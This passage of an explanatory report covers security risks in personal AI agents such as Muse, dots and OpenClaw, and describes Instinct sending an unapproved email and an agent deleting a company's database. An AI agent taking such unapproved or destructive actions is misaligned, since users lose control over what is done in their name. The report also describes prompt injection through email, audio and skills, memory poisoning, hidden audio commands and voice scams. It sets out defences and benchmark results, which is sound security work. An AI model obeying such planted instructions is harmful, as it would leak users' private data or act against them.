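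Meyer et al. and Li et al. tested agents that answer calls rather than make them, so their results don't show how much Muse would tell a dishonest stranger. Keverenge reports no case of the other party deceiving Muse. ClawBeat reports that testers found Instinct susceptible to phishing, but doesn't connect this with phone calls.

A person may make a call that the user expects an AI agent to make. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that in a September test Meta let Muse hand requests to people in call centres, who then phoned the business. According to a Meta employee, one tester learned this only afterwards and worried about information they had shared believing that an AI would make the call. Someone asking for help with a psychiatrist's appointment could have the same worry.

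Meta told employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe. One employee replied that training "is not a [security] mechanism". Koebler describes an internal test and could not establish how often people made the calls. The report predates the November release, so it does not show whether contractors still make them. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also allows the company to engage third parties to complete a user's tasks. In these cases, a stranger can learn why the user is calling without deceiving the agent.

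When an AI voice calls an insurer and claims to represent a patient, the insurer has to decide whether the patient really sent it. A criminal's software can make the same claim and support it with the patient's stolen details. As more honest customers use agents, a synthetic voice will become a weaker sign of fraud, just as automated logins have for banks.

Google's calling feature, available on some Pixel phones, places the call from the user's own number. This gives the business some evidence of who is calling, although criminals can fake caller ID. The user can also read a live transcript and take over the call. That could stop the agent from disclosing something it shouldn't if the user is paying attention, but many people use an agent so that they don't have to follow the call.

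### Instructions carried in sound

An attacker can plant instructions for an agent in speech as well as in text. Some voice agents transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. Others use a model that processes audio directly, which can preserve acoustic detail that a transcript would lose. Both kinds of agent may pick up speech from people other than the user.

How many other people an agent hears depends on the product. A dot on a voice call might pick up a television in the same room. Instinct can access device sound, which could include a video, a voicemail or the other participants in an online meeting. Companies are also putting agents in places with more background speech. ABC News reports that Meta has announced a keychain-size device called Muse Charm and plans to bring Muse to its smart glasses. Keverenge reports that OpenAI is working on having dots help during live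 meetings.

For an attack to work, the agent must receive the attacker's sound, treat it as an instruction and have permission to carry it out. The developer can reduce the risk by making the agent accept commands only from the user's microphone or app and treat all other sound as information. This is easier for a video playing on a laptop, whose audio reaches the agent separately from the microphone input, than for a second voice in the room, which the microphone picks up along with the user's.

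In the bank test, the agents correctly handled 32 of the 33 calls in which callers openly spoke instructions meant to override the agents' rules. The remaining call was not graded. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) dismisses the simple approach of having a computer read the instructions aloud, because people notice it easily and it works poorly amid other noise. The paper instead studies a signal laid over the user's speech and the sounds around it. People hear the signal as harmless noise, but the model can recover an instruction from it.

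*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in ordinary sounds and music. The attack is "context-agnostic" because the attacker does not need to know what the user will ask. One defence examined in the paper shows the model examples of normal and hijacked exchanges and tells it to ignore malicious instructions, but this still relies on the model to recognize the attack.

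Meyer and colleagues describe Chen's attack as "white-box" and based on tampered audio. "White-box" means the attacker can examine the model's internal workings while preparing the sound. OpenAI does not publish those workings for the models behind dots, so an attacker would have to develop the sound on another model and hope it also worked on OpenAI's. Sound from a loudspeaker also changes as it crosses a room, which may damage a faint signal. An audio file that the user uploads or plays on a connected device avoids this problem.

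Both papers on hidden sound appeared before the release of Muse and dots. They give developers reason to test listening agents, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a Muse or dots user through sound.

### AI voices that deceive the user

A scammer does not need a personal agent to phone someone in their daughter's voice and ask for money. This situation is the only one of the four with substantial evidence of harm to the public, although the available figures do not separate imitated voices from other uses of AI. Raja Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports FBI figures for 2025 in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*. Americans filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams and reported losing $893 million, out of more than $20 billion lost to cybercrime in total. True losses may be higher, because victims do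 not always realize that a scammer used AI.

Qasim also describes criminals who imitate elderly or dead people to access inherited accounts. The criminal may be deceiving the bank rather than the family, in which case warning relatives about suspicious calls would not help. Qasim mentions no case of a scammer obtaining information from a personal agent.

Recognizing a voice by ear offers little protection. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites research in which commercial tools copied voices from a few seconds of speech, and the copies often fooled listeners. A scammer may therefore need far less of a person's speech to fool a relative than Hong and colleagues used against the voice check, though the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

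AI can also conduct the conversation. In 2024, Fang, Bowman and Kang showed that AI voice agents could carry out the steps of common phone scams, and Figueiredo and co-authors had an automated caller persuade volunteers to disclose personal information. More recent concern is about scams that last for days. In June 2026, Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues wrote in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* that models could not quite run such scams from beginning to end, but might within one to two years. They estimate that full automation would cut a scammer's costs by 90 percent or more and could at least double the number of successful scams and frauds. These are forecasts from Boston Consulting Group, which advises banks. AI agents have improved quickly since June, so fully automated scams could come sooner than the consultants expected.

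Scammers can also imitate personal agents. Users of dots are getting used to an AI voice that knows about their work and accounts, and Muse now has an avatar that talks with its user in real time. A scammer could phone a Muse user, claim to be Muse, and ask the user to read out a code "to finish the payment". The scammer would not need a recording of anyone in the user's family. If many customers' agents share a few standard voices, a recording of any customer's agent could serve as a sample. Users would be safer if agents never asked for codes by phone and companies told users this.

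### Checks that do not depend on the voice

A person who gets a suspicious call from someone claiming to be their bank or a relative can hang up and dial the number on their bank card or the one they already have for the relative. A scammer who can imitate a voice usually does not control the real bank's or relative's phone line. A bank can also call a customer back before acting on a request, provided it uses a number that was on file before the call.

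An agent that phones businesses also needs to get their numbers from a trusted source. For example, it could take a clinic's number from the patient portal instead of a web search or an email. This safeguard fails if an attacker has already planted a false number in the agent's memory, so a user who asks the agent for their bank's number should compare it with the one on their bank card.

A bank can confirm a phone request through a second channel by asking the customer to approve it in the bank's app, which displays the amount and the recipient. Even a caller who imitates the customer's voice perfectly can't approve the request without access to the app. A code sent by text is weaker because a scammer can persuade the customer to read it out.

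The confirmation also shouldn't go to an inbox that the agent reads, because someone who has taken over the agent would receive it too.

Hong and colleagues conclude that a voiceprint alone is unlikely to provide reliable protection and recommend combining it with other checks. A bank could still treat an unfamiliar voice as a reason for caution without accepting a familiar one as proof of identity. Voiceprints also work poorly for customers who use agents, because an honest agent calling in its own voice would fail the check. Banks that drop voiceprints still need a workable alternative for customers who depend on the phone, such as those who can't see a screen.

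**Limits on what an agent may disclose.** To book a dental appointment, an agent needs the user's name, phone number and free times, but not their bank balance or list of medicines. The provider could give the agent only the necessary details before the call and make it ask the user before disclosing anything else. OpenAI applies a similar principle to Presence, its product for companies that want AI agents to handle customer calls. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Presence for enterprise voice agents*, reports that each agent receives only the information and access its job requires.

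Mark Zuckerberg has said that Muse keeps passwords and credit cards in a "secure credential store" that the agent can't read. If the store works as he described, nobody can talk Muse into reading a stored password aloud. The store does not protect a diagnosis or a date of birth that Muse has read in an email. If someone on a call asks for such details, Muse should refer the request to the user, who may know that the real clinic would never ask for them.

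Agents that answer calls for banks and clinics also need limits. Software outside the language model should check the caller's answers to identity questions, and if the check fails, the agent should say so without revealing which detail was wrong. Call records can help after a disclosure. According to an internal Meta post that Koebler saw, Muse gives the user a transcript and a summary when a call ends. A user who finds an insurance number in the transcript can warn the insurer, but only after the person who answered the phone has received it.

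## Protections and what each one leaves open

An attack through a stranger's email harms the user only if several steps succeed. The agent has to read the email, the model has to follow the instructions in it, and the harness has to carry out the resulting tool request. If the attacker wants data, the data also has to reach them. A provider can put a protection at each step, so an attack that gets past one may fail at the next.

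| Protection | Attack it can stop | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | An email that openly orders the agent to ignore its user | An email that looks like ordinary work and asks for something plausible |
| Separating the user's request from outside text | A web page that gives the agent a new task | A document with false facts that the task requires the agent to use |
| Limiting data and tools | Theft through a route the provider has closed | A false answer to the user |
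| Checking actions before they run | Sending a bank statement to a stranger | A harmful action that looks routine |
| Isolating the workspace | A malicious program that tries to reach the user's laptop or another customer's files | Misuse of the accounts the user has connected |
| Asking the user | A payment the user recognizes as wrong | A request the user approves by habit, or one that misdescribes the action |

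### Training the model

Developers train models to prioritize the user's request over text from outsiders, and attackers have adapted. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that an early attack could be as simple as adding a direct order to a Wikipedia article. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a believable story. They read like normal office email and include a reason for each request.

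Security specialists often recommend an "AI firewall", a program that classifies incoming text as harmless or hostile before the agent reads it. According to OpenAI, these filters don't usually catch the more developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. If an email gives new bank details for the user's landlord, a filter that checks only the email can't determine whether the landlord has changed banks.

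OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and training won't prevent every mistake, so the employer's software also caps refunds. OpenAI likewise looks for places where an outsider's text could lead ChatGPT to a dangerous action, such as sending data to a third party, and adds limits there. OpenAI expects a highly capable model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says using one isn't always feasible or affordable. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that its defences for dots reduce the risk from planted instructions "but they do not eliminate it".

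Better training also can't stop attacks that give the model nothing to judge, such as a program hidden in a skill, which runs without the model reading it, or a thief giving orders from the user's account.

### Separating the user's request from outside text

In an ordinary agent, the model chooses each step after reading whatever the previous step returned, so a stranger's email can influence every later decision. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, fixes the steps in advance. One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If the task involves reading an email, a second, "quarantined" model extracts the needed date or address but can't use any tools.

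If the user asks the agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended, the plan might be to find Bob's email, extract the link and open the booking page. An outsider's email in the same search results could not add a step that forwards the inbox, because the plan was made before the agent read the email. But that email might still supply the wrong link if the quarantined model mistook it for Bob's. Similarly, if a medical record contained a false diagnosis, the agent would summarize the record as planned, and the summary would be wrong.

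Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less useful. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL is less successful at tasks because the model cannot revise its plan after seeing results. For example, if a user says "follow the instructions in the clinic's letter", the model cannot plan the task before reading the letter.

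CaMeL also has to treat the user's request as trusted. That is usually reasonable, but in Check Point's demonstrations against ChatGPT, a victim could paste in a malicious prompt from a website. CaMeL would send such a prompt straight to the model that writes the plan.

### Limiting tools: Lockdown Mode

A provider can also accept that outsiders will sometimes mislead the model, and remove the functions an attacker would need. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting launched in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans only, and began reaching personal accounts on June 4. Its restrictions are deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies them the same way every time, so a misled model can't lift them.

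The restrictions remove much of what makes ChatGPT an agent:

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only saved copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can upload them |
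| Programs made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for text and code | No network access |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access, and no changes that conflict with the setting's protections |
| Finances and shopping agents | Unavailable |

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still use data from connected apps that OpenAI has already copied to its own systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Searching that copy sends nothing to an outside service. Lockdown Mode therefore mostly removes one condition of Willison's lethal trifecta, the channel for sending data out, but leaves the other two, private data and text from strangers, in place.

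With the setting on, the three-account user could still ask ChatGPT about old email, but could not have it reply to that email or look up a bank balance through Finances. The setting would have blocked ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research to open a live web address. It would not reliably have stopped a false security alert in a summary, because hostile text can still reach the model in a saved page or an uploaded file. It also doesn't change how memory works, so it doesn't protect against memory poisoning.

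*OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but thought its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings can't fully block a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people and intends it for those who handle sensitive data or face more serious attackers. Even for these users, OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop data from leaving. Some risk remains from apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of functions and newly discovered attack methods.

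A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is convenient, but a person who wants a current search result may turn it off in the same conversation that contains their medical records. The setting doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention dots, so turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT may not restrict a user's dot.

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features that remain on in ChatGPT, Codex and its browser Atlas, because the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address their dangers. It plans to remove the label from a feature once the safeguards are good enough. The label helps users decide whether to use a feature but doesn't block anything.

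### Controlling who receives which data: GAAP

Lockdown Mode closes a route for all recipients, including the user's own doctor. GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a research system that Stanley and colleagues published in April 2026, is more selective. It lets an item of data leave only if the user has agreed that the recipient may have that item.

Suppose the three-account user asks an agent running under GAAP to email their latest blood test to a new specialist. The system works as follows:

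1. The user makes the request without including private details. GAAP keeps such details in a separate store, where each has a name, such as "date of birth". The model can see the names but not the values.
2. The model writes a plan as a list of tool calls, in a simple language made for this purpose. The plan refers to the blood test and the specialist's address without containing either.
3. GAAP's own software runs the plan and attaches a label to the blood test. Anything the plan makes from the test, such as a summary, gets the same label.
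4. Before each tool call, GAAP works out who would receive the data. An email reveals its contents to the mail provider as well as the recipient, while a file saved to OneDrive reveals them to Microsoft.
5. GAAP looks up whether the user has allowed or forbidden each of those parties to receive the blood test. If the user has not decided, GAAP pauses and asks. It saves the answer for next time, unless the user chooses to allow the transfer just once.
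6. After the email goes out, GAAP records who now has the test, so that it can label data that comes back from them later.

The record in the last step prevents a leak that a simpler system would miss. In the paper's example, an agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in. Later the user asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because GAAP recorded the earlier disclosure, it labels the confirmation as something that may contain the passport number. Without that record, the user would have to notice the number themselves.

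GAAP also labels steps that depend on private data without containing any. If the agent books an appointment only when a test is positive, the booking reveals the result, so GAAP gives the booking the test's label. When GAAP blocks a step, the plan continues with an error that has the same label, which keeps an attacker from learning anything from the refusal.

Stanley and colleagues consider an adversary who can read everything the model receives, controls everything it writes, and runs some or all of the outside services the agent uses. They guarantee that under their system, GAAP, this adversary learns no private data except what the user has authorized the model's provider or those services to receive. This holds even if the model obeys an attacker. The model could write a plan to email the user's blood test to a stranger, but GAAP's software will not run that step unless the user has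 agreed to it.

GAAP also treats the model provider as an outside party and needs the user's permission before sending it private data. An agent could therefore forward a blood test without the model receiving its contents. This protection against the provider works best when users run GAAP on their own computers. If a provider hosted GAAP in its own cloud, GAAP would still protect against planted instructions, but users would have to trust the provider to run it honestly.

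GAAP treats the user's request as public, so the user must keep private data out of it. Someone who types a diagnosis into the chat, as people often do, loses the protection for it. GAAP also relies on annotations, which describe who receives the data in each tool call and what the tool may return. Stanley and colleagues want an open community to write these and check them in public. For an untrusted tool, the default annotation assumes that any answer may contain any data the tool has received. That default is safe but may lead to more requests for the user's permission. Writing good annotations would be a lot of work for a product like dots, which can connect to more than 10,000 apps.

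GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in its authors' tests, including some that succeeded against other leading systems, but it lowered the rate of completed tasks by up to 10 percent. Users would also have to answer many questions at first, though fewer once GAAP has saved their answers for the people and services they deal with regularly.

GAAP keeps data confidential but doesn't protect its integrity, so an agent can still delete the clinic's letter or change an appointment if this sends no private data to an unauthorized party. GAAP also doesn't hide when the user makes requests or in what order.

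The permissions can be too broad. They cover an item and a recipient but not a purpose, so once the user has allowed an insurer to receive a diagnosis, a misled agent can send it to the insurer again for a reason the user would not have accepted. GAAP may also label a file by its location rather than its contents, so a user asked whether "file2.txt" may go to a colleague has to remember what is in it.

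Labels can also spread further than the data. If the model needs to see the blood test to decide what to do next, every step of its new plan carries the test's label. If the next step is to book a taxi, GAAP would have to ask the user whether the taxi company may receive the blood test, even if the booking doesn't mention it. A user who gets several such questions may stop taking them seriously.

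### How GAAP and CaMeL differ

In both systems, the model writes a plan and ordinary software runs it and tracks the data, but the systems protect against different harms.

| | CaMeL | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Data, and the choice of actions | Data only |
| Does it need to trust the model that writes the plan? | Yes | No |
| Who decides where data may go? | The developer, in advance | The user, as each case comes up |
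| Can the model revise its plan after seeing results? | No | Yes |
| Do permissions carry over to later tasks? | No | Yes |

GAAP seems better suited to a personal agent that works for months and has to react to what it reads. It is also the only system with all six features in the GAAP paper's comparison with CaMeL and other systems. But that comparison doesn't include protection against unwanted actions, where CaMeL would do better. If a stranger's email told the agent to cancel a biopsy, CaMeL could keep the cancellation out of a plan to summarize the inbox, while GAAP might allow it because the clinic already knows about the appointment.

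Stanley and colleagues say that designers could combine the approaches to protect both data and actions. A combined system would probably have drawbacks from both, including CaMeL's reliance on identifying which text to trust.

### Checks before dots and Muse act

Commercial agents also check actions before taking them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Users define what their dot can do by itself and can set preferences with Custom Rules. Muse has a gatekeeping process called Sentinel, a second agent that checks its actions online.

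A separate check can stop an attack that has already misled the main model. If an agent assigned to answer overnight email starts sending bank statements to an unknown address, the check may block the action because it isn't part of the task. Its reliability depends partly on whether the checker is also a language model and on what it reads. If it reads the same hostile email, the attacker can try to mislead both models. If it sees only the user's request and the proposed action, the email can't influence it directly, but it may lack the information needed to tell a real clinic's address from a false one. Stanley and colleagues observe that defences in which a model reads untrusted text can lower the success rate of attacks but can't eliminate them.

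The three-account user's agent saves a false address for the clinic in its notes in March, then sends the insurance form to that address, which belongs to a stranger, in June. Neither kind of checker would necessarily stop this, because the action matches both the user's request to send the form to the clinic and the address in the notes. To catch the error, a checker would have to compare the address with an independent source, such as the patient portal.

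Custom Rules depend on the user anticipating the problem. Someone might think to write a rule against spending more than $50, but not one against telling a restaurant about their medication. A rule such as "send test results only to my clinic" also depends on the agent correctly identifying the clinic.

### Isolating the workspace

Muse and dots run on separate computers in their providers' clouds (virtual machines, in Muse's case). A malicious program running there can't directly open files on the user's laptop and should not be able to reach another customer's machine. But the agent's computer is connected to the user's accounts, so a misled agent can still forward the user's email from there.

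In Check Point's September attack on ChatGPT, two isolated workspaces exchanged data through a shared service, so separation also depends on everything the workspaces have in common. Each new function may also need another exception to the isolation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes isolating its coding agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

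An isolated workspace can also preserve what an attacker planted in it. ChatGPT users can inspect their saved ChatGPT memories, but according to Xcelcor, OpenAI says that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT from sharing memories with the dot but does not delete what the dot already has. A user who suspects a planted memory, such as a false address, can pause the dot or delete it, though deleting the whole dot is drastic if only one memory is false.

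Separate machines give little protection against an insider at the provider, who may be able to read a machine's data from outside. Meta has promised a confidential virtual machine for a later version of Muse. In this kind of machine, the processor encrypts the working memory so the people who operate the hardware can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement of which software is running, and outsiders can check that statement.

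If it works as promised, a confidential machine would protect the user from a curious employee and make it harder for Meta to hand over data on request. It would not protect the user from a planted email, because the agent inside the machine must still read the data and act on it. The user would also depend on the software that Meta installs there. Data would lose the machine's protection if it left unencrypted, for instance in a request to a language model that runs elsewhere.

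No single protection covers all of these threats. For persistent agents like OpenClaw that its own staff use, OpenAI combines isolation, automatic review, a way to identify each agent, and monitoring of what the agents do.

### Asking the user

An approval step asks the user, who knows what they want, to check an action before the agent takes it. This can stop a wrong payment without anyone having to identify whether the cause is an attacker, a planted memory or the agent's own mistake. It only works if the user reads the request, which many users don't do.

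Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of these requests. It describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving.

A careful person would approve almost all requests if almost all of them were reasonable, so the 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A more useful measure is how often people refuse requests they should refuse, and few of the paid testers in Anthropic's August study did. Programmers' commands are harder to understand than a payment to a named shop, but an attacker needs only one approval, and these results give little reason to expect a tired user to refuse.

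Even an attentive user can only judge what the screen shows. If the model describes its own action, a misled model may present a transfer to a stranger as a routine refund. The user is safer if software outside the model fills in the recipient, amount and data directly from the pending action. ChatGPT Wallet's purchase screen shows the merchant, items and total, and GAAP's questions include the data and the recipient. These details can help a user notice an unfamiliar address, but not necessarily a fake merchant that looks familiar.

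Providers have tried to make approvals rarer so that people pay more attention to the ones that remain. Claude Code's auto mode lets classifiers, programs that sort actions by risk, make many of the decisions. GAAP saves the user's earlier answers. Both reduce the number of clicks, but a classifier can misjudge an action, and a saved answer still applies when the user would now say no.

OpenAI goes further for money transfers and password changes by requiring a dot's user to carry them out personally. This takes more effort than a click, so people are less likely to do it by reflex, but doing it for every email would be too tedious.

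Dots also gained an Activity view on December 2, which lists a dot's current and past tasks, with the steps of each. Xcelcor recommends opening it once a week. This is sensible because the view can reveal an unexpected email or a strange website, but someone could have a stolen test result for as long as a week before the user checks.

An intruder in the user's account can approve requests too, so the user has to end the intruder's session. ChatGPT's Active Sessions page, which OpenAI introduced in June, lists signed-in devices and lets the user sign out of all of them. Mascellino notes that signing out can take up to 30 minutes and that the page doesn't cover sessions in other companies' apps.

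### When the agent oversteps by itself

Some losses happen without an attacker. One investor who tested Instinct said it sent an email nobody had approved, and an agent in one of Kang's cases deleted a company's database. The email was harmless, and the database belonged to a business rather than a person, but a personal agent with permission to delete mail or cancel appointments could make either kind of mistake.

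Many of the protections against attackers don't help when the agent itself makes a mistake. An isolated workspace keeps strangers out, but the agent can still make errors inside it. CaMeL protects the plan from outsiders, but if the model misunderstands the user, the software will carry out the wrong plan. OpenAI's account of safety in dots starts with a model built to understand what the user means, which addresses the cause of many such errors. But if the request was vague, the model can't settle what the user meant.

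Limits that apply regardless of why the agent acts work better. GAAP blocks an unauthorized disclosure whether an attacker tricked the model or the model made a mistake. It would therefore stop an agent that mixed up two contacts from sending a diagnosis to the wrong one, unless the user had already allowed that person to receive it. It would not stop an agent from deleting a database. Protecting against that requires narrower permissions or a copy that the agent can't reach. For example, a token that allows the agent to read email but not delete it protects messages from being deleted because of a stranger's instructions or the user's badly worded request to "clean up my inbox".

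Approval steps help most when the mistake is visible in the request. A payment of $9,000 instead of $900 would probably stand out. The mistake in the three-account user's hospital bill is harder to spot, because the approval screen can show the correct hospital, date and $900 amount without showing that the insurer should have paid. To catch it, the agent would have to check the insurer's decision before asking for approval, or the user would have to know that the agent hadn't checked.

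## How the risk is tested and measured

A company can look for weaknesses in its agent by paying experts to attack it. If they steal a test user's email, the company learns that the theft is possible, but not how often the attack would work. To measure that, it needs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which it can rerun on each new model or defence.

### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

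Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet in April 2025, before releasing it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026) describes the work.

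The testers started with a threat model that divided Comet into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the servers ran the chat and the agent. The testers then looked for tools that could carry data between the two zones. They found one that fetched the content of a web address, one that controlled the browser and one that searched the browsing history.

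These tools created a way to steal data. The user's browser was already signed in to private accounts, so the assistant could open and read private pages. It could then visit another site and send the text to whoever ran it. The assistant also read web pages written by strangers, and one of those pages might be able to trigger the theft.

In tests, Comet's assistant sent a user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. The user had to be signed in to Gmail in Comet and ask the assistant to summarize a page that the attacker controlled. The testers built five working attacks, using planted text that posed as summarizing instructions, a security check, a system message or a message from the user. After a trivial edit to the text of one attack, the assistant recognized it as fraudulent.

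Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the audit shows that the theft was possible but not how likely it was. The map of data paths may stay useful longer, because a path stays open whatever wording an attacker tries. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the work helped the company close the gaps before launch, but the published account does not report a retest.

Trail of Bits recommends that other companies map these paths before release and give an agent only the permissions it needs. It also advises them to assign separate levels of trust to system instructions, user requests and outside content, and to check and monitor what the agent reads as they would any other untrusted input. Finally, it recommends collecting known attacks and running them against the product regularly, which is close to what a benchmark does.

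### PASB: attacks on a working OpenClaw agent

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, built a benchmark called PASB (Personalized Agent Security Bench) and ran it on OpenClaw. They used the real software in an isolated workspace, with made-up secrets and web pages they controlled. Each secret was a unique string of text, so a program could check whether the agent had revealed it.

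In PASB, the attacker can message the agent directly, plant text in content it reads, and alter what its tools return. The attacker can't see inside the model but can watch the agent's answers and tool calls and use them to adjust the next attempt. A stranger who sends an email would usually see much less.

The main test used 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do serious damage, for example by sending messages, moving funds or exporting data. In each trial, the user made a harmless request, and the result of the agent's first tool call contained planted instructions to use one of these skills. The attack counted as successful if the agent called that skill in its next step. The table gives the success rates for the strongest attack, which combined several methods.

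| Model | No defence | Markers around outside text | Protective text around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.9% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.7% | 25.9% | 17.1% |

A second set of 160 cases tested the agent's memory. Without a defence, attackers extracted an item from long-term memory in 54.0 to 62.5 percent of trials, depending on the model, and changed one in 60.4 to 71.5 percent. To change an item, the attacker ordered the agent directly, as in an earlier OpenClaw poisoning study, so the rates for changing items don't show how often a stranger could do it by email.

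All three models date from 2024, and current agents would probably do better. PASB's definition of a successful attack also includes damage that occurs after the attacker has stopped, but the published tables record only whether the agent called a skill, revealed an item or changed its memory. They don't show whether a changed memory affects later tasks.

PASB excludes attacks that take over the computer, alter OpenClaw's code or flood the network. It also excludes data that leaves without passing through the agent's tools, so it would miss files that a program hidden in a skill sends out by itself.

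### AgentSecBench: labelling a secret or removing it

A defence can label outside text as untrusted, or it can remove dangerous material before the model reads it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, compared these approaches in May with three small tasks, which they call games:

- The model summarizes a document that contains a planted instruction to output a certain marker.
- The model answers a question about one customer while another customer's record, containing a secret string, is in the same text.
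- The model may use one tool, but text returned by a tool tells it to use a forbidden one.

The attacker can influence the documents and tool results but not the user's request, the system's instructions or the defence. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the marker, the secret or the name of the forbidden action. Every attack has a harmless counterpart without the planted material, to check whether the model would produce the same output anyway. The model never did so in the harmless versions.

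Alpay and Alpay ran eight versions of each task on two models under six conditions, each with and without the attack, for a total of 576 runs. The table shows their published rates as the number of successful attacks out of 16.

| Defence | Followed the planted instruction | Revealed the other customer's secret | Chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Labels around outside text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
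| Filter that replaces suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing the other customer's secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden actions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels made the secret leak more often in AgentSecBench, although similar markers roughly halved the success rate of attacks in PASB. One possible reason is that AgentSecBench's Qwen3 models, which are tiny by current standards at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, didn't understand the labels. Protection by removing the secret doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because a model is very unlikely to guess a random string it has never received.

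In the first column, the models never followed the planted instruction even without a defence, so the zeros in the rows below are not evidence that the defences work against it.

Removing secrets is also easier in this test than in a personal agent. The software could identify the string that belonged to another customer and delete it. But the three-account user is entitled to everything in all three accounts, and an agent has to read a blood test to explain it. Whether a disclosure is harmful depends on who receives it, and the research system GAAP checks the recipient.

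AgentSecBench does not cover attackers who adapt over several messages or disguise their text. It looks for exact strings, so it would miss a secret that the model paraphrased. It also never carries out the actions the model chooses.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is successful attempts divided by total attempts, and testers count both differently. PASB counts a call to a dangerous skill as a success, while AgentSecBench checks for a string. In an earlier test of Claude as a browser agent, Anthropic counted only the attacks the model encountered as attempts, which left out planted text it never reached. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often a user's agent would come across planted text.

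A low rate can also mislead because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
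| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |

Email is free, so a stranger can try to fool an agent 100 times. If a new model is fooled one-tenth as often, an attacker can roughly cancel that improvement by sending ten times as many emails.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In July 2026 Anthropic published tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Claude Opus 5 operated a computer screen. With extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off, 0.54 percent of the attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of them. But all the successes were in one scenario, where roughly 7.5 percent of attempts worked. The average therefore understates the risk for a user whose everyday tasks resemble that scenario.

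Attempts also depend on each other when an attacker learns from earlier failures. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections, can revise an attack after seeing how its target responds. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt in this way. Its attacks usually come from tests on earlier models, and developers may have trained newer models to resist similar ones. A high score may therefore mean only that the model resists familiar wording. In the Comet audit, a small edit to the wording changed the result of one attack.

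Reports of an attack success rate should state the number of attempts and the kind of task. VentureBeat gives an example from February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

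Tests can also overstate the danger. An automated attacker may practise on the exact scenario used for scoring, while a criminal usually doesn't know how the target's agent works. Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice and block the criminal.

### Figures for the models behind current agents

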